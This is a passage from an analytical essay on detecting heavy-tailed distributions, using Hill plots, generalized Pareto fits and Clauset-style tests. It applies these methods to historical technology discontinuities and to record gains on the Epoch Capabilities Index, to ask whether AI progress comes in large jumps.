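One fit therefore covers power-law, exponential and bounded tails, and the confidence interval for ξ shows which remain possible. The extra flexibility makes the estimate less precise. With n events above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for a pure power-law fit. For 100 events and a true tail exponent of 2 (ξ = 0.5), the standard errors are 0.15 and 0.05.

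The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its shape parameter ξ approaches zero, the value for an exponential, as the threshold rises. At realistic thresholds it looks like a power law. For a lognormal with σ = 0.99, the generalized Pareto distribution that best matches the tail just above the threshold has ξ = 0.24 when the threshold is set to keep the top 1 percent of events, and ξ = 0.21 when it keeps the top 0.1 percent. An estimate of 0.2 is therefore compatible with a lognormal, even if the data are plentiful and the confidence interval excludes zero.

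The theorem does not specify how high the threshold has to be. Analysts use several plots to choose it and to check the result.

**Hill plot.** The Hill estimator applies the maximum-likelihood formula to the k largest events, using the next largest as the threshold. A Hill plot shows the estimated exponent for each k, and the analyst looks for a range of k where it is stable. For the ten losses, it stays between 0.60 and 0.63 for every k from 1 to 9. This narrow range overstates the precision, because each estimate reuses the events behind the one before. Even at k = 9, the standard error is 0.20. For a large sample from the lognormal just mentioned, the estimated exponent would rise as k shrinks, from about 2.1 for the top 10 percent of events to 3.0 for the top 1 percent and 3.6 for the top 0.1 percent.

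Hill plots of real data are often too erratic to have a stable range. In *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) choose k with a resampling method called the double bootstrap, which minimises the expected error. They also use the Moments and Kernel estimators, which, unlike the Hill estimator, can return zero or negative values of ξ and so can show that a tail is not a power law.

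A **mean-excess plot** shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which the events above u exceed it. The plot is flat for an exponential distribution and rises in a straight line with slope 1/(a − 1) for a power law with a above 1. For a lognormal it rises more and more slowly, and for a bounded tail it eventually falls. The ten losses have a mean excess of 15 above a threshold of 1, 38 above 5 and 80 above 20, but the last figure comes from one loss. If a is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold and the plot mostly reflects the largest event.

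The **maximum-to-sum check** divides the largest event so far by the sum of all events so far, and tracks the ratio as events are added. If the mean is finite, the ratio tends to zero. Squaring the sizes first gives the same check for the variance. For the ten losses the ratio is 100/145.8 = 0.69, compared with an average of 0.29 for ten draws from an exponential distribution. A single value is weak evidence because the ratio jumps whenever a new largest event arrives. It is better to plot the ratio's whole path, and to repeat the plot with the events in several random orders.

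Clauset and colleagues' procedure is better for deciding which distribution the data follow, for instance when two theories predict different ones, but it needs hundreds of events in the tail and their exact sizes. The generalized Pareto distribution is better for estimating the chance of a loss somewhat larger than any on record, or for finding out whether the tail is heavy at all, because it doesn't assume a power law. With fewer than about 50 events above the threshold, neither method gives a firm answer, but the plots are still worth drawing because they show whether one event is responsible for the result.

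### How many observations it takes to separate a power law from a lognormal

The far tail of a lognormal is almost straight on logarithmic axes over any short range. Raising the threshold makes it straighter, so an analyst needs more events to detect the curvature. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of 100 or fewer were too small to reject the power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential.

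The table gives a rough estimate of how many events are needed for the likelihood-ratio test to have an 80 percent chance of favouring the lognormal with p below 0.1, assuming that the data come from a lognormal and the threshold is fixed. This number depends only on how far into the tail the threshold lies, not on the median or σ.

| Threshold | Events needed above it | Events needed in total |
|---|---|---|
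| Median | about 190 | about 370 |
| Top 10 percent | about 860 | about 8,600 |
| Top 1 percent | about 2,600 | about 260,000 |

A more specialised test, which treats the power law as a limiting case of the lognormal, needs fewer than half as many observations, but few lists of disasters are long enough even for that. Clauset and colleagues could not distinguish the two distributions for wars (70 observations in the tail), terrorist attacks (547), American cities (580) or citations of scientific papers (3,455). They could rule out the lognormal in only one of their 24 datasets.

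An exponential is much easier to rule out. It was ruled out in 21 of the 24 datasets, including the 70 wars. A small dataset can therefore provide good evidence that a tail is heavy without establishing its exact shape.

A power law is more likely to fail the test of fit when the sample is large, because no real quantity follows a simple formula exactly and enough data will reveal even tiny deviations. Four of the five datasets with more than 5,000 events in the tail failed the test, compared with three of the other 19. The result may therefore reflect the sample size rather than how closely the tail follows a power law.

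### How strict the test should be

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same test results. In an article in *Science*, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter wrote that "the overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing, citing Clauset and colleagues. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Rah Power Laws*, on Overcoming Bias, that the cited paper found at least moderate support for a power law in all but three cases, and that no other specific distribution fit significantly better in those three. He considered this "resounding support for power laws".

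They differ mostly in how they count the ten datasets that the truncated power law fits better. Hanson counts them as successes. Cosma Shalizi, one of the procedure's three authors, answered that the truncation removes exactly the enormous events that make power laws alarming. Hanson accepted that this reduces worst-case fears but still thought the possibility of such events deserved attention. On the blog Three-Toed Sloth (2012), Shalizi added that when support for a pure power law is weak, "you don't really have empirical evidence" for mega-disaster scenarios.

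Shalizi is right that a fitted power law is not evidence about events far larger than any on record, but neither are its fitted rivals. For wars and terrorist attacks, a truncated power law did not fit significantly better than an untruncated one, so the data do not show an upper limit on size either. A planner would go beyond the data either by treating the power law as established or by dismissing the largest events because it is unproven.

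*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) disputed the belief of many network scientists that most real networks are "scale-free", meaning that the number of links per node follows a power law. The paper applied the procedure to 928 networks from biology, technology, transport, information and social life, and defined several levels of evidence. The weakest direct level required only that the power law pass the test of fit in at least half of the graphs derived from a network, and 29 percent of networks met it. Only 4 percent met the strongest level, which also required at least 50 nodes in the tail, a density exponent between 2 and 3, and no better rival in almost every graph.

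Broido and Clauset also write that a lognormal fits as well as or better than a power law in 88 percent of networks. The lognormal fit better in 48 percent, and the comparison was inconclusive in 40 percent. The power law fit better in the other 12 percent, so by the same way of counting it fits as well as or better than the lognormal in 52 percent. Excluding the fungal and slime-mould networks, which make up 28 percent of the collection and none of which is scale-free, raises the share that reaches the weakest direct level from 29 to 40 percent.

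Voitalov and colleagues object to Broido and Clauset's definition, which requires an exact power law above a threshold. Real processes are noisy and mixed, and even the best-known model of how scale-free networks grow, in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, does not produce an exact power law. Voitalov and colleagues instead use regular variation, the standard definition in statistics. Under it, a distribution counts as a power law if S(x) = ℓ(x)·x^(−a), where ℓ(x) is any function, such as the logarithm, that changes so slowly that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed t > 0.

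"Scale-free Networks Well Done" applies the Hill, Moments and Kernel estimators to 115 networks. It classes a network as power-law if all three give a shape parameter above 0.25 (a tail exponent below 4), as not power-law if any gives zero or less, and as "hardly power-law" otherwise. By this standard, 49 percent of the undirected networks are power-law. The paper acknowledges that the 0.25 boundary is arbitrary.

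Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no test on a finite amount of data can confirm or reject that a distribution meets the broader definition. In one of their examples, a distribution is uniform between 1 and 2, except that one value in 5,000 comes from a power law with an infinite mean. A sample much smaller than 5,000 will usually contain no values from the tail. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a power law with a tail exponent of 1 and a gradual cut-off around 500 looks like a pure power law until the sample is well above 500. In a third example, a model of a growing network shows no visible departure from a power law until it has about 10^17 nodes, although its limiting distribution is not a power law.

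Others have criticised the strict test on different grounds. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) warns that standard maximum-likelihood methods can falsely reject a true power law when the observations are correlated. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, argues that researchers could avoid the controversy by adjusting their terminology.

Holme's suggestion resolves much of the dispute. Broido and Clauset ask whether an exact power law describes the data, while Voitalov and colleagues ask how the tail behaves as sizes become infinitely large. A safety planner usually wants to know the probability of an event, say, ten times as large as the record. A strict test can reject a power law because of a deviation too small to affect that probability, and regular variation puts no limit on how large a network or a loss must be before the power law appears. For planning,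 calculating the probability under every distribution that the comparisons don't rule out is more useful than deciding what to call the tail.

### Verdicts an analyst can return

| Result of the tests | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The exponential beats the power law and the lognormal, or the interval for ξ lies below zero | No heavy tail within the observed range |
| The power law and the lognormal both beat the exponential, and neither beats the other | Heavy tail, exact shape unknown |
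| The lognormal beats the power law and passes its own test of fit | Lognormal |
| The truncated power law beats the pure one and passes its own test of fit | Power law up to a limit |
| The power law passes the test of fit and beats every rival | Power law within the observed range |
| Every distribution fails the test of fit | None of these shapes; check for mixed types of event or drift over time |
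| No comparison is significant, or one event decides the result | The data cannot decide |

If a power law is still a candidate, a separate question is whether the mean is finite. The data support a finite mean if the whole confidence interval for the tail exponent lies above 1, and an infinite mean if the whole interval lies below 1.

For the ten losses, the formal comparisons suggest a heavy tail but don't identify its shape. That result disappears if the loss of 100 is removed, and the interval for the exponent includes 1, so the data are inconclusive. The insurer still has to set a price, and it can calculate the premium under both the power law and the lognormal, with a cap on the payout so that both premiums are finite, and compare the two. If the cap is low, the choice of distribution may make little difference to the premium.

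## Jumps in the history of technology and research

People who expect sudden jumps in AI often cite earlier jumps in other technologies, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. The best-known collection of such jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. Because the collection records the size of each jump, we can fit a tail to the distribution of sizes.

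AI Impacts calls these jumps discontinuities and measures them in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of at least 10 years and classed those of at least 100 years as large.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, ship sizes, book production and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They chose these areas because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity, and there were 88 discontinuities in all, 39 of them large. One invention can cause jumps in several trends, so the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, 29 of which produced at least one large discontinuity.

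Many of these jumps occurred in data too sparse or noisy to establish a trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists only ten events that produced a large and clear departure from an established trend: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

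None of the ten involves AI. The rating of the best chess program showed no ten-year discontinuity between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one in error rates either. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. A jump equal to ten years of progress is also hard to achieve in a field that is already improving quickly.

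### The implied tail exponent

Of the 88 discontinuities, 44 percent reached 100 years. Under a power law that starts at 10 years, the chance of reaching 100 is 10^(−a), so the tail exponent is

a = −log₁₀(39/88) = 0.35.

Counting events instead gives −log₁₀(29/63) = 0.34. Both estimates are far below 1, so both power laws have infinite means. The table compares them with the sizes that AI Impacts published.

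| Size of jump | Discontinuities found | Predicted with a = 0.35 | Events found | Predicted with a = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 88 | 63 | 63 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 39 | 29 | 29 |
| 1,000 years or more | 17 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| 10,000 years or more | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The power law fits well for jumps of up to 1,000 years, but no jump reaches 10,000. Maximum likelihood, which uses every size, therefore gives slightly higher exponents of 0.43 for the discontinuities and 0.45 for the events, with standard errors of about 0.05. An exponential distribution fits the 63 events far worse than a power law does. The best-fitting lognormal makes the events about three times as probable as the power law does, which is too small a difference to decide between the two. Taken at face value, the data are heavy-tailed.

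### Why the exponent is misleading

AI Impacts calculates the old rate by dividing all earlier progress on a trend, P, by the length of the trend, T. The size of a jump J is then

T × J/P − (years since the previous record).

The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on how far back the trend goes. The Eiffel Tower was 131 metres taller than the previous record holder. This is a discontinuity of 9,449 years against a trend of record heights that begins in 10,000 BC, but 54 years against the trend in the tallest structures standing since 1874. The Eiffel Tower and the Pyramid of Djoser each appear in three trends of structure height and together account for 60 percent of all the years in the list.

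Dividing each discontinuity by T, the length of the trend before it, partly solves this problem. Seventeen events produced a discontinuity longer than that trend. For the largest ratio from each event, the tail exponent is 0.71, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 1.09. Even this exponent is weak evidence about the jumps, because dividing by small estimated rates tends to produce an exponent of 1 whatever the distribution of the jumps.

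The choice of trend line matters as much. AI Impacts calculated that the first nuclear weapons were a jump of about 6,800 years by assuming that the power of explosives had grown exponentially. With a straight-line trend, the same data give a jump of 3.8 million years.

The jumps in ship size are more disputable because they depend on the assumed trend. With linear or exponential trends, the Royal Navy's largest ships show eleven discontinuities in tonnage and eight in displacement. Grace notes that both series look more like a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. All nineteen discontinuities disappear when measured against a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern's jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The whole collection would then have 37 large jumps out of 69, and the implied exponent would fall from 0.35 to 0.27.

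The selection of cases also makes the tail look heavier, just as selective reporting does for incidents. If the researchers were five times as likely to notice a jump for each tenfold increase in its size, a true exponent of 1.05 would look like 0.35. Keeping only the 20 discontinuities that AI Impacts judged to be clear departures makes the problem worse, because a larger jump is easier to recognise against a noisy trend. Fourteen of the 20 are large, which gives an exponent of 0.15.

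The data also contain some errors. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* counts eight discontinuities, four of them large, while the project's full list has five for bridge spans, three of them large. Grace would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten clearest events.

The share of total progress that came from jumps is a better measure of whether a few jumps dominate. AI Impacts calculates that large, clear discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend, or 38 percent in trends that had at least one. These trends were chosen for their jumps, so the share in a typical technology is probably lower. Big jumps were important in some technologies, but even in this collection most progress came from smaller steps.

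The frequency of jumps also depended on what was measured. Thirteen of the 16 trends in a single product feature, such as building height, had a discontinuity. Only two of the six trends closer to a product's purpose had one, and neither was large. A jump in a feature may matter little. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

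A threshold can also turn gradual progress into a jump. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. They first did so in 1919, and the record then reflected sixteen years of improvement at once. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, with enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. An AI benchmark that gives credit only for completed tasks could produce jumps in the same way.

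### A base rate for jumps

Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how common jumps are by looking at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 19 discontinuities were big, so 24 percent of the technologies had a big one.

Sempere guessed that a closer investigation would confirm about a third of the big jumps as large and clear by AI Impacts' standard. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, which Sempere rounded to a 10 percent chance that a technology ever has such a jump. For technologies that do, the estimated chance of a jump in any given year is about 1 percent. For AI, Sempere raised these figures to 30 percent and 2 percent, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, but admitted that the adjustment was not principled. The two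 AI figures together imply about a 10 percent chance of a large, clear jump in AI within 20 years.

Sempere's frequency is a better basis for a forecast than AI Impacts' figure of 32 percent of trends, but it rests on one person's reading of mostly encyclopedia articles. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, clear discontinuities in three of them. That suggests a higher rate than Sempere's, although eight cases are too few to be sure. Sempere's categories also have no numerical bounds, so they provide a frequency but no tail exponent.

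### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

A general base rate for jumps is useful for AI only if AI progress resembles progress elsewhere. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's early arguments about this. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but expects many organisations around the world to share in it. If progress came in unusually large lumps, one team could leap far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thinks this unlikely, because research on innovation has usually found that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives the example of locomotives, whose biggest improvements since about 1800 were a small part of the total.

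Their disagreement sharpened in 2017, when Google DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and surpassed human players after three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky considered this evidence for sudden gains. The program discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and became stronger as a result, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from no match for professionals to far better than any human. Yudkowsky had expected such speed to come mainly from AI's ability to improve itself, but AlphaGo Zero made its gains without that ability.

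Hanson replied that one large event should barely change our estimate of a distribution. One big earthquake, or one terror attack as large as 9/11, is weak evidence about how common such events are. Two large AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Whether this reply works depends on how much we already know about the distribution. If 500 past attacks give a tail exponent of 1.5, adding a new attack 200 times the size of the threshold lowers the estimate only to 1.48. With just five past attacks and the same exponent, adding the new one lowers the estimate to 0.70. Earthquakes and terror attacks have long records, but major AI advances do not. Hanson can treat AlphaGo Zero as one more event among many only by assuming that AI belongs with innovation in general, which Yudkowsky disputes.

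AlphaGo Zero is nevertheless weak evidence for Yudkowsky's position, because it became famous for being striking and because Go is a closed game with perfect information and a clear winner. By 2019 Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing.

### Hanson's citation test

Hanson also proposed a test that could prove him wrong. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He cited an article in *Science* reporting that most disciplines follow the same curve, which it fits with a lognormal, when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson predicted that citations would be no more unequal among recent machine-learning papers than among papers in most other fields.

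There is enough data to compare citation inequality between fields. If citations are roughly lognormal, 1,000 papers determine σ, which measures their inequality, to within about 2 percent. A 10 percent difference in σ between two fields would then be clear from 1,000 papers in each.

The closest thing to this test on recent AI papers is *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which fits power laws to citation counts in several subfields over five periods. The fits have an R² of around 0.8, which is weak evidence for a power law because many other curves would fit about as well. Citations were least concentrated in research on the web and information retrieval, where the most-cited paper had only about 150 citations. In machine learning, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had more than 20,000. Machine learning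 and computer vision also had much higher values of the curve's scale parameter, but that parameter can rise just because a field publishes more papers. The paper compares AI subfields only with one another, not with other disciplines, so Hanson's prediction remains untested.

Studies of citations in other fields disagree about the shape of the tail. *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years* (Thelwall and Wilson, 2015) compared several distributions in 20 subjects and rejected the power law. The lognormal and a modified power law each fitted best in some subjects. *On the Heterogeneous Distributions in Paper Citations* (2018), which covers 42 million papers, finds that yearly citations per paper tend to be lognormal in every discipline, except in the year of publication. After adjustment for journal prestige, they follow a power law with a cut-off. *Scientometric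 engineering* (2021) finds that a lognormal also describes citations among arXiv preprints better than a power law does, but both fail for roughly the top 1 in 100,000.

The question of lumpiness matters most at the very top of the distribution. *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions* (2012) examines physics papers, which had 24 citations on average. A lognormal fits the 99.7 percent of papers with fewer than 400 citations, but the 190 papers with more than 1,000 have far more citations than either a lognormal or a power law predicts. In samples of about 1,000 papers, the lognormal and the power law fit equally well, and the extra papers at the top are not visible. A test based on the bulk of machine-learning papers could therefore miss the kind of advance that Yudkowsky has in mind.

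Citations across computer science had a heavy but not extreme tail before the current AI boom. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) uses Clauset and colleagues' method and finds a power law in the top 4 percent of journal articles, with a density exponent of 2.80. The tail exponent is therefore 1.80, so the top 1 percent of articles in this tail received about 13 percent of the tail's citations.

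Citations may also be a poor measure of lumpiness. Hanson later conceded that they might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field. Every field would then have the same distribution of citations, even if some had much larger advances than others. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but it would explain why the curve is the same across disciplines. He suggested patent values as a more direct test. A commenter on Hanson's post raised a different problem, using the example of the first atomic bomb. Many small inventions each added nothing to the maximum explosive yield until, together, they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Citations could therefore be spread evenly over many papers even when what a technology can do jumps suddenly.

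### Advances in electronic components

Product catalogues record performance directly. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses 1.74 million records of electronic components to study how the best available products improve. Punctuated equilibrium is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability interrupted by short bursts of change. For each capability, such as memory chip clock speed, M'Hamdi and Jeong took the 99th percentile of each year's products and tracked the highest value reached so far. They counted a rise of more than about 26 percent between observations as a substantial advance.

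In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes of advance (78 percent) lasted a single observed year. Across 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied on average 79 percent of the three-year improvement, measured in logarithms.

Gradual or light-tailed progress can produce percentages similar to these. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in 11 percent of the years observed. If advances came independently at that rate, 89 percent of episodes would last a single year, which is more than M'Hamdi and Jeong found. If a capability also did not improve at all in half of the years, and its gains in the other years were exponentially distributed, the first year would supply an average of 77 percent of the three-year improvement. That is close to the observed 79 percent, without any heavy tail. M'Hamdi and Jeong caution that their figure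 does not measure how much of a capability's improvement over its whole history came from its few largest advances.

They also tested whether the advances were predictable. One model used four facts about a capability's history, such as the time since its last advance. A second model added 20 indicators of the surrounding market, including competition between manufacturers and the spread of products on sale. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. The chance of correctly ranking a year with an advance above a year without one fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and in 15 of the 19 years tested. When the larger model forecast a 20 to 30 percent chance of an advance, one followed only 11 percent of the time.

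The simpler model was not much use either. Its mean squared error was 0.0980, slightly worse than the 0.0975 from giving every capability the same 11 percent chance every year.

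## Record gains on AI capability indexes

AI models have no catalogue like the one for electronic components. A benchmark usually distinguishes between the best models for only a few years before their scores approach its maximum. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine scores from different benchmarks into one longer record. The ECI is the best available data for testing whether AI capability grows in a few large jumps.

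### How the index works

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed the method, which adapts a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent.

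Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates or computing power. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

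### Are the gains heavy-tailed?

Epoch AI's table of scores, based on data from 1 September 2026, lists 13 successive record holders among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first is OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024 with a score of 136.64, and the last is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with 162.48. The twelve gains from each record to the next are 6.03, 1.96, 2.43, 0.45, 2.49, 0.29, 2.77, 2.01, 1.15, 2.33, 3.16 and 0.77 points.

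The mean gain is 2.15 points. The largest gain is 2.8 times the mean and accounts for 23 percent of the total progress. In samples of twelve draws from an exponential distribution, the largest draw is on average 3.1 times the sample mean, and it is at least 2.8 times the mean in 58 percent of samples.

Starting the list at o1-mini leaves out an even larger gain, the 6.64 points by which o1-mini beat the previous record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. Adding that gain and the four before it extends the series back to GPT-4 in March 2023.

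Three newer records extend the series. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 166 for Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue, report 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November. These scores are rounded and come from later versions of the index, so the three gains of about 3.5, 3 and 5 points are approximate.

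| Series | Gains | Mean gain | Largest gain divided by mean | Average ratio for an exponential | Chance of a ratio at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to Fable 5 | 12 | 2.15 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 58% |
| o1-mini to Fable 5.2 | 15 | 2.49 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 87% |
| GPT-4 to Fable 5 | 17 | 2.13 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 58% |
| GPT-4 to Fable 5.2 | 20 | 2.39 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 81% |

In every version, the ratio of the largest gain to the mean gain is slightly lower than the average for an exponential distribution. The same is true within each of the three leading companies. When we count each company's own records from its first model in the September table, the ratio is 2.8 for OpenAI, 2.3 for Anthropic and 2.4 for Google, compared with exponential averages of 3.2, 3.2 and 2.9.

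This ratio is a weak test, however, because a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 would typically give a ratio of about 2.9 in a sample of twelve, no higher than the observed one. Such a power law would put half of all gains within 1.6 times the smallest, but only two of the twelve are that small. A power law could still describe the larger gains.

For the eight gains of 1.96 points or more, the maximum-likelihood tail exponent is 3.1 (standard error 1.1). These gains are 1.6 times as probable under this power law as under the best-fitting exponential (p = 0.4). Adding the three newer gains lowers the exponent to 2.4 (standard error 0.7, 95 percent interval 1.1 to 3.8), but the data are then 1.3 times as probable under the exponential. If the tail is a power law, its mean is probably finite, but its variance may be infinite.

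The data are too limited to show whether record gains are heavy-tailed. One or two gains don't appear to dominate the total, which is evidence against the most extreme version of the claim about jumps, but the tail could still be moderately heavy. Records above the threshold have been set about five times a year, so collecting the 50 that Clauset and colleagues suggest would take about eight more years.

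None of these gains comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models, so ten years of progress would be 140 points. The best score has risen by only 48 points since GPT-4.

### Errors as large as the gains

In the September table, the 90 percent intervals for record holders are between 2.8 and 6.4 points wide, excluding GPT-5, whose score is fixed. For eleven of the twelve gains, the two models' intervals overlap. The exception is the gain from o1-mini to o1.

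Overlapping intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two models is better, because the models share many benchmarks and therefore some of their errors. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) recommends this method partly because it allows direct comparisons. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored about 3 points lower. If the errors are roughly normal, this implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. The twelve gains have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so measurement error of that size could account for most of their variation.

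Revisions add to the problem. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164, while later issues of *The Epoch Brief* gave them 169 and 166. The three-point revision to Astra's score is larger than the average gain. Epoch AI explains that new benchmark results can shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed.

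Scores close to 100 percent are another source of error. The formula can't produce a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9 percent. If it used 99 percent instead, the capability implied by a perfect score would fall by 11 points on ARC-AGI alone and by 29 points on WeirdML alone. Results on other benchmarks limit the effect on the final score, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) finds that the choice still affects it.

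### Which releases count

A list of records leaves out most releases, including some that were large improvements for their developer. Google's June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145.84, which would have been a record if OpenAI had not released two higher-scoring models, o3 and o4-mini, about two months earlier. A record gain therefore depends on what competitors have already released as well as on the size of a technical advance.

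The gains also depend on the timing and number of releases. The two smallest, 0.29 and 0.45 points, came from GPT-5 Pro and o3-pro, which are stronger versions of models that OpenAI had released about two months earlier. If we count each with the model it is based on, ten gains remain and the ratio of the largest to the mean falls from 2.8 to 2.3. Longer gaps between releases make individual gains larger. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro would have gained 5.8 points instead of 3.2 with the same capability.

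The list also omits how long each gain took. Progress can accelerate because records become more frequent, even if the size of the gains doesn't change.

### A scale that depends on a model

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so we can't say whether a new model was "a big leap" or a small increment. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. The logistic formula makes ECI points equal by assumption, but nobody has shown that a point is the same amount of capability at 130 as at 170.

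This objection applies to any claim about the size of jumps, including the claim that they are small. It matters less for comparisons between nearby scores, because most reasonable scales would rank the gains there in the same order.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that Astra set records overall and in mathematics, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the ECI on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees.

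Straight lines on the index may also be partly an artefact. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that researchers create new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and that developers train models with benchmarks in mind. Either practice could make progress look more regular than it is.

### When scoring creates a jump

Some benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model's error rate per step halves every year, from 40 percent to 20, 10 and 5. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises from almost zero to 1, 12 and 36 percent. Someone who scores each step separately sees 60, 80, 90 and 95 percent, and might conclude that progress is slowing.

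*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. Other researchers had described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the examples in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match with the right answer. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, accuracy improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

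Critics replied that harsh scoring rules are sometimes the right ones, because a user who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with one wrong digit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also reports tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scoring. Scoring rules therefore explain many apparent jumps, but not all.

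The ECI corrects for part of this effect because its formula models scores as rising quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range and slowly at either end. At a steady gain of 14 ECI points a year, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 20 to 80 percent in about eleven months, while the same rise takes two and a half years on WeirdML. A newspaper that followed only ARC-AGI could therefore report a breakthrough even though the underlying rate had not changed.

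### Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest candidate for a recent jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic runs its own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, this version is fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with those from the public version.

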